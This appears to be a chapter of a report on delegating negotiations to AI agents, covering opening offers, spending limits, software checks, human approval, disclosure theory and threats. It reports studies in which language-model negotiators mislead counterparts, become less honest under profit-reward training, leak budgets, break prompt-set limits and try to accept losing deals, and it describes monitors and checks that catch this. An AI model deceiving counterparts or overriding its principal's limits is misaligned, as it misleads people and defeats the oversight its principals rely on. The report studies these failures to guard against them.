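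Warm agents closed more deals. In the rental and job talks, which covered several issues, they also earned more points for themselves and created more value for the two sides combined. But among talks that ended in a deal, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant agents got more, and warmth had no significant effect on combined value. Warmth seems to have helped mainly by keeping the other side negotiating.

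The scoring heavily penalised failure to reach a deal. Between 31 and 37 per cent of final-round talks ended without one, depending on the exercise. An agent that failed to agree on the chair got nothing, and in the other two exercises it got 500 points out of a possible 3,500. A principal with a good fallback loses less when talks fail, so it has less to gain from a warm agent. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as saying that warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may stay even if treated coldly.

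An agent can be warm and still press hard. MIT Sloan describes an entry whose prompt called for ruthless tactics, and other agents routinely walked away from it. Another prompt told its agent to build rapport like a therapist, then use whatever it learned to get as much value as possible, and that agent did well for both itself and its counterparts. Some entries also succeeded through manipulation that works on AI agents but not on people. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. An experiment that changed only the warmth of a prompt would be stronger evidence.

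In Anthropic's market, bargaining style made little difference to prices. Employees who had asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less either. This suggests that the prices a principal names matter more than the bargaining style it requests, although people who named high prices may just have owned more valuable items.

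In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. They varied at random how much each side cared about each term. The final price closely followed the first price that either side proposed and depended only weakly on how much either side cared about price.

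A principal should therefore choose its agent's opening offer. If B's agent opens by offering A 40 MW, the talks may settle near that figure even if A badly needs more. A can check for this beforehand by simulating talks with different opening offers and needs. If the results change with the opening offer but not with the needs, the agent is anchoring on the first number it sees.

Cosentino and colleagues also gave some agents a ranked list of what the other side wanted. A good negotiator would use such a list to trade things it values little for things it values more. The researchers scored contracts from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, the ideal. Sellers averaged 0.446 without the list and 0.402 with it. The average for their buyers, who had no list, rose from 0.650 to 0.719 when the sellers had one. Talks failed in 22 per cent of cases when sellers had the list, compared with 13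 per cent when they did not.

The models' written reasoning showed that they had understood the list. The sellers moved towards what the buyer wanted but asked for too little in return. Requiring both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer did not make the agreements more efficient. When both agents had the list, it raised the failure rate from 13 to 20 per cent. The researchers repeated their tests on DeepSeek-R1, but that model is old too, and newer ones may trade better.

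Suppose A's agent learns that B needs most of its power at night. It should offer B more night-time power in exchange for daytime megawatts, but an agent like these might give up the night-time power for almost nothing. A could set an exchange rate in advance, such as one daytime megawatt for every two at night, and have ordinary software compare each offer with it. A would then see at once when its agent was accepting too little in return, though this would not make the agent a good strategist.

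The principal can also set its agent's patience by putting a discount factor in the prompt. In Liang and Xu's experiments, these discount factors explained 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the design produced. This report recommended earlier that the prompt give the principal's true discount factor, but Liang and Xu point out that a principal may gain more by giving a different one. In the earlier Rubinstein example, where both discount factors were 0.9, A's share would rise from 52.6 MW to 69 MW if its agent bargained as though its factor were 0.95 and B's agent believed this.

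That condition is hard to meet. Both agents in the experiments knew both discount factors, whereas B has no reason to believe what A says about its patience. If both firms exaggerate, neither gains an advantage and the talks may drag on. The tactic also raises a question of honesty, which the next section discusses. A firm that gives its agent its true discount factor at least knows what the agent is optimising, and can tell from the length of the talks whether the agent is using that figure.

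### What limit to tell the agent

An agent may treat its spending limit as the amount it is expected to pay. Zhu and colleagues gave buyers five different budgets, from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. Buyers with more money bargained less, and the average discount varied by almost nine percentage points across the budgets. Some of this difference arises because a buyer that keeps to a budget below the retail price can only buy at a discount. But four of the nine models sometimes paid more than the retail price when they had a large budget.

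The transcripts show how this happened. The seller asked about the budget early on, and the buyer revealed it, although it had been prompted not to unless necessary. The seller then based its price on that figure, and the buyer accepted. An agent cannot leak a number it does not have, so a principal should not give its agent access to a bank balance or maximum budget that the agent does not need.

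Leaving out the limit also causes problems. Liang and Xu cite an experiment by Chen and Huang in which a language model acting as a supplier needed an explicit minimum profit to bargain stably. The principal can instead give the agent a working limit stricter than the principal's true reservation value.

If A could get 15 MW at another site, for example, it might tell its agent to accept nothing below 45 MW from the shared connection. If B refuses to go that high, the agent reports back and someone at A decides whether to lower the limit. This takes time, and if nobody is available, A could lose a deal at 40 MW that it would have accepted.

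The record of past talks shows whether the working limit is right. If it is too strict, talks will break down even though the last offer was better than the principal's true fallback. If it is too loose, or the agent has revealed it, deals will cluster just above it. A principal that negotiates only once has no such record and must rely on simulations.

### Limits that the agent cannot override

An agent may break a limit that is set only in its prompt. Zhu and colleagues told AI buyers to reject any price above their budget, but violation rates ranged from 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Even o3, the best negotiator in the study, went over budget in 2.7 per cent of cases. Sellers also agreed to prices below cost, most often when the buyer's budget was very low. Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5 per cent of cases when the buyer's budget was below the wholesale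 cost.

Liang and Xu's agents also had instructions to reject losing contracts and the formulas for calculating their profits. The flagship models accepted no losing contracts. But each tier ran only 720 negotiations in the core experiment, and models that accept a losing contract once in every 300 negotiations could still accept none in 720. At that rate, a company that signs thousands of supply contracts would have several bad ones.

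The remedy is to put ordinary software between the agent and the contract. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check, especially for weaker models. The agent can say what it likes during the talks, but its acceptance binds the principal only if the terms pass the check. For A, the software could block any deal that:

- gives A less than its true reservation value;
- allocates more than 100 MW in total;
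- contains a term that A has not approved in advance, such as a promise to disconnect first in a shortage.

The true reservation value should be stored in this software, where the negotiating agent cannot see it. When the software refuses a deal, it should not give a reason, or the agent could work out the value by proposing one deal after another. Each blocked deal is also a warning about the agent, and if the software blocks deals often, the principal should replace the model or rewrite its instructions. An agent that often breaks limits the software can check may also be making mistakes that nobody can check for.

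The software has to read the terms correctly. Liang and Xu let their agents talk freely and used GPT-4o-mini to extract the final contract. They compared its readings of a sample of 300 negotiations with those of a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The readings matched every time on whether there was a deal, and on the quantity in all 276 deals. They differed on one payment because the contract gave a price per unit where the total belonged, and a search of all the contracts found four such cases. In a purchase of 50 units, that confusion would understate the payment fifty-fold. Binding terms should therefore go into fixed fields with stated units.

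A principal could go further and restrict the agents to numerical offers, with no conversation. This removes many ways to mislead an agent, but it also changes who gains. When GPT-5-mini played both sides in Liang and Xu's experiments, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent without conversation. With Google's stronger models, the split shifted towards the seller. A principal should test its agent again after any such change.

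The agent also needs a limit on how long it can negotiate. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers, especially weaker models with low budgets, kept asking for discounts after the seller had stated its lowest price. These talks ran to the maximum of 30 rounds without a deal or a refusal. A stopping rule prevents this, but a very tight one would hurt better agents. In Liang and Xu's study, the flagship models took more rounds and made better use of the possible gains. A sensible rule would stop the talks after several rounds in which neither side has changed its offer.

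### When a person should decide

Anthropic let its agents close deals without approval, but says it doesn't think people should deploy them this way. One agent bought its principal a snowboard he already owned. Another invented a story about moving house while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog. A budget check would have missed both mistakes, but the person concerned would have spotted either one immediately.

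Approval is less likely to catch weak bargaining. The employees in that experiment thought Haiku's deals were as fair as Opus's, so they would probably have approved them. An approver needs something to compare the deal with, such as recent prices or the results other models got in simulations of the same talks. Without a comparison, approval mainly catches deals that are odd or plainly harmful.

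A person also can't review every deal. Walmart uses agents for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, where individual attention would cost more than it saves. The principal therefore has to decide in advance which deals need approval, based mainly on how much it could lose and whether it could undo the deal. A should have a person approve a grid agreement that will last for decades, but its agent could trade 2 MW with B for a single evening without approval. Approval also makes sense when a deal has an unfamiliar kind of term or may harm people outside it.

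Approval isn't working as a check if the reviewer passes every deal within seconds. The principal can test for this by occasionally submitting a deliberately bad deal. Requiring approval can also give the other side's agent a reason to save a concession for the next round, in case management rejects the first deal. The two sides should therefore agree at the start whether their agents can bind them.

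Principals can also leave the bargaining to people and use a model as an adviser. There is little evidence on this arrangement, and Vaccaro and colleagues left AI-assisted negotiation between people for future research. But a model could do for a human negotiator the kind of preparation that helped their winning agent, such as weighing each issue and setting a walk-away point. This arrangement can fail if the negotiator follows poor advice without checking it or ignores good advice, so the principal should record both the advice and the offers.

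It is unclear whether a person would bargain better than a model. Language agents have outperformed trained Yale MBAs, according to the developers' own post, *PieArena: Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs*. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, a Google DeepMind study (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared 216 people, several language models and custom-built Bayesian agents in the same multiplayer bargaining games. A Bayesian agent estimates how likely the others are to accept an offer and updates that estimate as the others respond. People and language models did about equally well overall. The Bayesian agents gained the most, though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

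An agent can risk frequent rejection only if the talks continue after a refusal. An offer that would bring A an extra 10 MW and succeeds half the time is worth 5 MW on average, more than a safe offer worth 4 MW. The same offer would be reckless if a refusal ended the talks and A lost its whole share. When the terms are numerical and there are many chances to agree, a principal might do best to let a conventional program choose the offers and a language model write the messages. Cosentino and colleagues similarly propose that agents search explicitly through sequences of offers.

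Fully delegating a single negotiation over 100 MW would save A a few days of staff time but put its whole project at risk. A would do better to have a model prepare the case and simulate B's likely responses, while a person makes the binding offers. Delegation makes more sense for the small power trades that follow, where mistakes do little harm and A can learn from the results.

### When one side has the better agent

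A large firm can usually afford a better model than a small supplier or a household. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers who use a small model on a phone to bargain with a merchant's more powerful one. In their tests, buyers with weaker models overpaid by at most about 2 per cent, but such losses would add up over many purchases. They advise users to be careful about what they delegate, but this does not help someone who cannot see the loss. Anthropic also warns that differences between agents could deepen existing inequality, and notes that there is no legal framework for AI models that trade on people's behalf.

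A marketplace could give everyone the same model. This would remove the gap between Opus and Haiku, but it would not guarantee equal shares. When Liang and Xu used Alibaba's models on both sides, the buyers got 70 per cent of the gains. The marketplace would have to test the model as both buyer and seller and correct any bias through the instructions.

Disclosure is easier to introduce. If both sides had to name the model they use, a small supplier would at least know when it faced a much stronger one. But the supplier could learn little from the name alone, because a model's results depend on its role and its opponent. Publishing the average terms each model has obtained as a buyer and as a seller would be more useful. A supplier could then see whether its agent usually sells for less than others do.

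A shared bargaining rule helps more because it leaves less for the agents to argue over. If A and B have agreed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and an engineer has confirmed how much each can use, the division is the same whichever model each side uses. A better agent could still gain by disputing the figures, so the weaker party needs independent verification more than a cleverer model. This approach suits standard deals with measurable terms, but it doesn't help a party whose real problem is having poor options if the talks fail.

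Holding back the stronger agent would usually be a mistake. In Liang and Xu's results, flagship models realised 98.9 per cent of the possible gains and baseline models 91 per cent, so there is more to share when both sides bargain well. Public money or a marketplace's fees would do more good if spent on better agents for the weaker parties.

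## Deciding what the agents disclose and what they believe

Two skilled agents can still miss a good deal when each knows something the other doesn't. Suppose A and B have divided their connection, and A now wants to buy 10 MW of B's share for a year. The block is worth $600,000 to A, and giving it up would cost B $400,000, so any price in between would benefit both firms. But neither firm knows the other's figure. If A's agent revealed its own, B's agent could ask for $599,000, much as sellers did with the AI buyers that leaked their budgets. So A's agent bids low, B's agent asks for a high price, and the firms may lose a trade worth $200,000 to them combined.

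### What private information costs

No bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem, as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved under these conditions:

- One seller and one buyer trade a single indivisible item for money, and each cares only about its expected gain.
- Each knows what the item is worth to itself but sees the other's valuation as an independent random draw from a continuous range.
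- The two ranges overlap, so a trade might or might not benefit both sides.
- Either side can stay out if it expects to lose, and no outsider puts in money.

The theorem is that under these conditions no procedure can ensure that a trade happens whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and only then. This covers haggling, sealed bids and honest brokers, because any procedure can be replaced by a broker who asks both sides for their valuations and then plays each side's strategy for it. Both sides would tell such a broker the truth, so it is enough to study brokers of this kind. For honesty to be its best choice, each side must receive roughly the whole gain that its honesty makes possible. The trade produces that gain only once, so somebody else would have to pay for the second side's share.

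In the standard example, the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, in millions of dollars. The buyer names a bid and the seller names an ask at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint between the two.

Suppose B asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, so that its asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If A raises its bid b slightly, it gains v − b on each extra trade it wins. But it also pays half of the increase on every trade it would have made anyway, and the number of those is proportional to b − 1/4. A's best bid balances the two effects:

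v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, so b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

The same reasoning shows that B's ask is its best reply to A's bid, so this is an equilibrium. The firms trade only if 2v/3 + 1/12 is at least 2c/3 + 1/4, which means v must exceed c by at least 1/4. With the figures above, the deal fails because A bids about $483,000 and B asks for about $517,000.

The average loss follows from the gap d = v − c, which has probability density 1 − d when it is positive. Integrating d(1 − d) from 0 to 1 gives an expected gain of 1/6 if every beneficial trade happens. Integrating from 1/4 to 1 gives 9/64, or about 84 per cent of that. The firms miss 44 per cent of the beneficial trades, but only those with the smallest gains. On average, they realise about $141,000 of a possible $167,000.

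Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better in this case. An outsider who wanted every beneficial trade to happen would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average, which equals the expected gain from trade.

This result already assumes perfectly rational parties, so more intelligent agents would not avoid it. It may also apply to less rational agents, since Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, extended the impossibility to players who reason only a few steps ahead, provided that the procedure must still make honesty worthwhile for them.

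Changing the conditions of the trade helps more. If every value A might have exceeded every cost B might have, a fixed price between the two ranges would always work. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) finds that efficient trade is often possible when the value each party places on the item depends on how much money they have, as long as private information does not affect their preferences too strongly.

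Initial ownership also matters. Lecture notes from Ohio State University describe a case where each side starts with half of an item. Both report their values, and whoever reports more buys the other half for a third of that reported value. Neither knows in advance whether it will buy or sell, so the temptation to understate offsets the temptation to overstate, and the item always goes to the side that values it more. A grid operator that expects firms to trade spare capacity could therefore help by giving them equal rights to that capacity at the start.

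The same notes make explicit an assumption that matters more for AI: neither side can prove its valuation to the other.

### Bluffing about strength

Private information can also cause wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argued that there is almost always a settlement that rational states would both prefer to a costly and risky fight. They may still fail to reach it because each has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it.

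Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it, whoever wins. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and only Country 2 knows which it is. A strong Country 2 expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war, so it rejects any smaller share, while a weak one expects 30 − 10 = 20.

Country 1 can offer 60, which Country 2 always accepts, and keep 40. Or it can offer 20. A weak Country 2 accepts this, and Country 1 keeps 80, but a strong Country 2 fights, and Country 1 gets an expected 20. The low offer is better on average whenever Country 1 puts the chance of a strong opponent below two-thirds. Country 1 then goes to war with every strong opponent, although both would have preferred the 60–40 split. Country 2 cannot prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak country would announce the same thing.

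*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's account to states competing to develop superintelligent AI. The post suggests that private information adds to the risk of a pre-emptive war, but gives more weight to promises that nobody can enforce.

If Country 2 could prove its strength, Country 1 would offer 60 and there would be no war. Economists have a general argument that parties with such proof will use it. The strongest party reveals its strength first, and the others then assume that anyone who stays silent is weaker. That gives the next strongest a reason to reveal its strength too, and this continues until others can infer every party's strength. The argument can fail if proof takes a lot of resources, if others don't know who can provide it, or if it would also reveal other information.

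*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts a war example to show this last problem. Inspectors who assess Country 2's army will also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack. Without inspection, Country 1 has an even chance of guessing the location and would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, so it does not try. After inspection, it would attack. A strong Country 2 would get 60 from the settlement, no more than it expects from war, and would then suffer the attack as well, so it refuses the inspection.

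If Country 2 could reveal its strength without revealing the location, it could safely prove what matters for the bargain. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss when such partial disclosure is enough for efficiency and note that it isn't always. In the grid example, an engineer could certify that B needs 60 MW without showing A hourly power records that might identify B's customers. But if the firms are bargaining over the hourly pattern, B can't leave it out.

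### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each agent decide what to reveal on the basis of what the other has bound itself to do. With two agents, it works as follows:

1. Each agent learns its own principal's private information.
2. Without seeing the other's choice, each agent submits a commitment with two rules, one for when to reveal its information and one for how to act. Both rules can depend on the other agent's commitment.
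3. If both have submitted the commitments that the plan calls for, each reveals its information to the other, and both take the actions that the plan sets for those facts.
4. If one agent has submitted anything else, the other reveals nothing to it and acts so as to keep its expected payoff as low as possible.

For the 10 MW block, both agents could commit to reveal v and c and to trade at the midpoint whenever v exceeds c. If A's agent submitted a different commitment, B's agent would keep c secret and refuse to sell. With the figures above, the firms would trade at $500,000. Over all possible values, their combined gain would average the full $167,000 instead of $141,000.

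In the war example, Country 2 would admit inspectors only if Country 1 had bound itself to accept the peaceful split and not to exploit the weak point. Country 1 would still learn where the weak point is but could no longer use that information.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with these abilities can reach any outcome in equilibrium, including an efficient one, if the parties' actions can produce it and each side, given its own information, expects to do at least as well from it as from being punished. An earlier model by Françoise Forges had conditional commitments but no disclosure, so its outcomes also had to make honesty worthwhile. This requirement blocks efficiency in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Verified disclosure removes the requirement because an agent cannot reveal a false type.

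The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Each agent must be able to prove its information and show that its commitment really governs its behaviour. The agents must start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is, and if the plan involves chance, they need a random signal that both can see. The theorem also does not determine which efficient outcome they will choose, so talks could still fail if the agents disagree about what is fair. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their model as an ideal that neither today's institutions nor AI systems can meet.

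They also found a more robust way to implement it. Commitments that require an exact match would reject a harmless variant, so they designed a program that simulates the other agent's program and checks whether it would disclose and cooperate. To avoid endless simulation, the program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability e. An agent that cheats can exploit this, but it gains at most 1/(1 − e)² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff when e is 1 per cent. A later section covers agents that read each other's programs more generally.

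An agent that lets another agent read its code could give away private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping an agent's strategy and its secrets in separate modules, or placing copies of both agents in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other fully but report only what the commitments allow, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. A neural network's commitments may be spread across millions of parameters, so this would probably require developers to cooperate long before their agents meet.

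### How language models use what they know

Current agents mostly exchange claims that the other side cannot check. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested how honest these claims are and whether dishonesty gets an agent a better deal. Five models bargained with copies of themselves over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. For up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a trade could always benefit both.

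The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit and ran 320 negotiations per model. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models tested, rated honesty on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without misleading, and 4 meant being fully helpful even against one's own interest.

When only one side knew both limits, its honesty score averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and role. The informed agents rarely lied outright but regularly misled. For example, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. The uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, on a scale where 2 meant critical evaluation and 4 meant complete trust.

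Yet the informed side got the worse deal, the opposite of what theory predicts. The buyer took between 58 and 70 per cent of the surplus when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller took between 62 and 68 per cent when only the buyer knew them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed agents made ambitious opening offers because they didn't know the other side's limit, and the informed agents conceded towards those offers. This resembles the car negotiations described earlier, in which sellers did worse when they had a list of the other side's priorities.

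Training made the agents better at bargaining and less honest. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, with a reward equal to its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. Nothing in the reward encouraged deception. Training only the buyer lowered prices by about 45 per cent of the surplus and reduced its honesty score by 0.35. Training only the seller raised prices by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the method, and cut its honesty score by up to 0.72. In one case, the average price rose above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

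Training one model to play both sides against itself moved prices in the seller's favour rather than to a fair compromise. The agents also closed fewer deals, and total welfare fell by up to 14 per cent of the available surplus when one side was better informed. When neither side knew the other's limit, the trained seller's honesty fell by 0.24 to 0.43.

These were one-off negotiations over small sums, and the trained model had its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A stronger model that meets the same partners again might learn that a reputation for honesty is valuable. Still, a developer should not assume that rewarding each agent for its own profit will lead the agents to cooperate.

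### How much each agent should know

A marketplace can also decide what the agents know about each other. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared information rules across ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own gain. Under the minimal rule, an agent knew only its own values. Under the partial rule, it also had coarse information about the others, such as which goods they preferred or whether any price would benefit both sides. Under the full rule, it knew the others' exact values.

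The agents swapped goods, haggled over one item, or each submitted one sealed price in an auction with three buyers and three sellers. For swaps and auctions, the results below are the percentage of possible gains that the agents realised. For haggling, an equal split scores 1, a 95–5 split scores 0.19 and no deal scores 0.

| Setting | Model | Partial information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
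| Swapping two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swapping two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Haggling, six messages | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Haggling, six messages | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Full information helped some agents find better trades but also showed them how much they could demand. In the auctions, sellers set asking prices further above their costs and most buyers bid further below their values, so profitable trades failed. Total gains fell for nine of the ten models. The human traders in *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* still converged on competitive prices with full information. The AI agents had no second round to correct their bids, which may explain some of the difference.

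Grok 4.7's agents agreed every time when they bargained with full information, compared with 80 per cent of the time under the partial rule. But they divided the surplus very unequally, with the agent that made the first offer usually taking most of it.

Exact values became more useful as the trades grew more complicated. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, full information led to higher total gains than partial information for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol. A and B might therefore need only a rough idea of each other's priorities to trade daytime for night-time power, but more detail for a contract with many linked terms.

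Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the information to a mediator, another copy of the same model instructed to maximise the total gain. It proposed a swap that both agents could accept or reject. In this test, with four models, a fully informed mediator came close to the maximum. When information was partial, direct talks did better than the mediator because the agents could learn from each other's offers.

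One negotiation shows how a false claim can ruin a deal. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 25. The seller noted in its private reasoning that this would bring a profit of 2.6, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably somewhat above 25 and raised its offer to 26. The seller rejected that too, and both got nothing. Erdogan and colleagues caution that this example does not prove that the seller meant to deceive or that its claim caused the buyer to raise its offer.

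Some agents also tried to accept losing deals. In 270 haggling negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 did this 13 times, and the software check blocked every attempt. In 11 of those cases, the model tried to accept even though its own explanation recommended rejecting the deal. One buyer tried to accept a price of 55 for an item worth 41.4 to it. None of the attempts happened under full information, but checking a deal against the agent's own values is a safer remedy than revealing the other side's values.

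### Choosing what to disclose

For A and B, disclosing everything would be quick and take little effort. It works best when they have already agreed on a rule for dividing the surplus, because neither can then use the other's figures to demand more. Without such a rule, the side that makes the last credible offer can push the other close to the worst terms it would accept. When GPT-5.1 sellers knew the buyer's exact value and could make a single offer, they took 97.3 per cent of the surplus in completed deals. Disclosure also can't be undone, so A could use what it learned about B's costs in later talks.

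A trusted third party can keep each firm's exact figures from the other and reveal only its proposed terms or whether a deal is possible. The firms must pay for this service and accept the risk of leaks or bias. More seriously, the third party has to learn the true values. Erdogan and colleagues gave their mediator correct figures, but a real mediator would have to ask the firms, which would still have reasons to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also applies to honest brokers, so a mediator that relies on unverified reports cannot recover all the missed trades.

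Proof deals with that problem, but it takes time and money and may expose other secrets. In the 10 MW block example, private information costs the firms about $26,000 per negotiation on average. An audit that costs more than this is not worth buying for one such trade, though it could be for a connection agreement that lasts decades. Optional proof also puts pressure on a firm with an innocent reason to stay silent, because the other side may assume the worst.

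A and B would probably do best to have an engineer certify their capacities, to tell each other their broad priorities, and to keep their reservation values private. If a mediator needs exact costs, they should give it supporting documents along with the figures. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives a reason to be cautious about disclosing more. In some equilibria of its model, a party that can prove its information is worse off than if it had no proof.

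An agent can keep a reservation value private without lying about it. In the split-the-difference auction, both sides name prices that differ from their true values without making any false statement. Similarly, if A sets a working limit of 45 MW, its agent can truthfully say that it has no authority to accept less, but it should not say that A would be better off with no deal. A also should not give its agent a false discount factor to repeat as fact, since A would then be lying through its agent. The informed agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* gained little by misleading others, so a principal may lose very little by banning false statements.

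### Detecting deception

A principal can check its own agent fairly easily, because it knows its costs, limits and rival offers. Software can compare every figure the agent states about these with the principal's records, and hold back messages that don't match. Where the agent's reasoning is visible, a second model can look for places where it contradicts the agent's messages, as with the seller's claim about its cost. Finding none doesn't prove that the agent is honest, since it may mislead without writing that down.

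The principal should check the agent's offers as well as its messages. The model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained against itself kept sending similar bland messages while its prices moved past the other side's limit. A filter that read only the messages would have missed the change. The principal can detect such changes by simulating talks in which both sides' limits are known to it. These simulations can also show whether further training has made the agent less honest.

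Checking the other side's claims is harder. A's agent should ask whether B would make the same claim if it were false, and if so, give it little weight. The agent can do this without being hostile. In one of the swaps that Erdogan and colleagues describe, GPT-5.1 claimed that no beneficial trade existed. A Gemini agent challenged the claim and secured an exchange with the largest possible total gain. In another, GPT-5.1 called an offer "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's own share from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent. The other agent calculated the shares and objected, and they settled on more equal terms.

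The contract can allow audits after the deal for facts that leave a record. In the earlier example of Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, A could gain 5.4 MW by exaggerating its capacity. Suppose an auditor checks one deal in five and detects any lie in the deals it checks. If caught, A returns the extra power and pays a penalty. A gets away with the lie four times as often as it is caught, so the penalty must be worth more than about 21 MW to make lying unprofitable. More frequent audits would allow a smaller penalty, which matters if a large one would bankrupt a firm that had made an honest mistake.

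## Preparing an agent to face threats

An agent that checks claims is still vulnerable to threats that its opponent intends to carry out. Suppose B's agent stops arguing about what each firm needs and announces that B will block the access road to A's site unless A gives up some of its power. A's agent must decide whether to concede. Its decision will also affect later deals, because B and other firms will learn from it whether threatening A works.

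### Threats, hard offers and warnings

If B's agent says that B will not sign for less than 60 MW, it is making a hard offer. A can refuse and be no worse off than if the talks had never begun. If the agent says that the transformer will trip whenever A draws more than 70 MW on a winter evening, it is giving a warning, since B does not choose that result. If it says that B will block the road unless A concedes, it is making a threat. Blocking the road would leave A worse off than having no deal. B would also lose by it, and would do it only to make A concede. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes threats in similar terms, as announcing a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in carrying out.

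An agent needs to distinguish threats from hard offers and warnings. If it mistakes a hard offer for a threat and refuses, it loses a deal that its principal wanted. If it dismisses a warning as a threat, it fails to prevent the problem, such as a transformer tripping. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann (2017) considers it quite difficult to distinguish threats from trade that benefits both sides.

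Much of the difficulty is in choosing a baseline for "worse". Suppose B owns the road and has let A use it as a favour. If B closes the road to A because A won't accept 40 MW, A is worse off than it was yesterday but no worse off than if the firms had never dealt with each other. Using yesterday as the baseline also lets B cheat. B could block the road on Monday and offer on Tuesday to reopen it for 10 MW, which would look like an offer of help. Legal rights make a better baseline if A has a right of way, but two states may not agree on what rights they have.

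Another test is to ask what B would do if it knew that A would never concede. B's announcement is a warning if B would close the road anyway, for repairs, and a threat if B would leave it open. But A can't see B's intentions. The test also doesn't separate threats from hard offers, because a firm that holds out for 60 MW would often take 50 if it knew that the other side would never give more.

The choice of disagreement point can change the division even if nobody carries out a threat. Nash's rule gives each firm 50 MW when both get nothing without a deal. Suppose B can show that, without a deal, it would do damage worth 20 MW to A and lose the equivalent of 5 MW itself. If the firms accept this as the disagreement point, Nash's rule maximises (x + 20)(105 − x), where x is A's share in MW, and A's share falls to 42.5 MW. A and B should therefore agree in advance that the disagreement point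 is what each firm has if the other simply walks away. They should also list what each already has, including the use of the road, so that both agents can recognise a threat to take it away.

### When a threat pays

Let v be the prize that the threatener demands, c the cost to it of carrying out the threat, and p the probability that the target concedes. If the threatener always carries out its threat after a refusal, it expects to gain pv − (1 − p)c. The threat pays if

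pv > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c/(v + c).

Suppose the power that B demands is worth $1 million to either firm, and blocking the road would cost B $100,000. The threat pays if p, its chance of success, is greater than 1/11, because one success makes up for ten failures. If blocking the road cost B only $10,000, the threshold would fall to 1/101, so any technology that makes threats cheaper to carry out will make more of them worth trying.

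The harm to A is not a term in the formula, but it matters indirectly because A is more likely to concede when it has more to lose. B therefore has a reason to look for acts that would hurt A a great deal with little loss to B.

If A refuses, B would lose 100 by carrying out the threat and gain nothing in this dispute. If A knows that B would back down, the threat gives A no reason to give in. But B might still carry it out to protect its reputation, or because it gave its agent instructions that nobody can change. The next section covers such ways of committing in advance.

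A can also make the threat more expensive for B to carry out. If A's agent concedes 30 per cent of the time, the threat stops being profitable once c exceeds 300/0.7, or about 429. A contract that fined B 330 for blocking the road, on top of the original cost of 100, would remove B's incentive to threaten without A's agent having to concede less often, provided someone could collect the fine.

### Choosing a refusal policy

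The simplest policy is to refuse every threat. If B believes that A's agent will refuse, B expects to lose 100 by threatening and has no reason to try. The agent doesn't need to know how much B would lose or estimate the harm.

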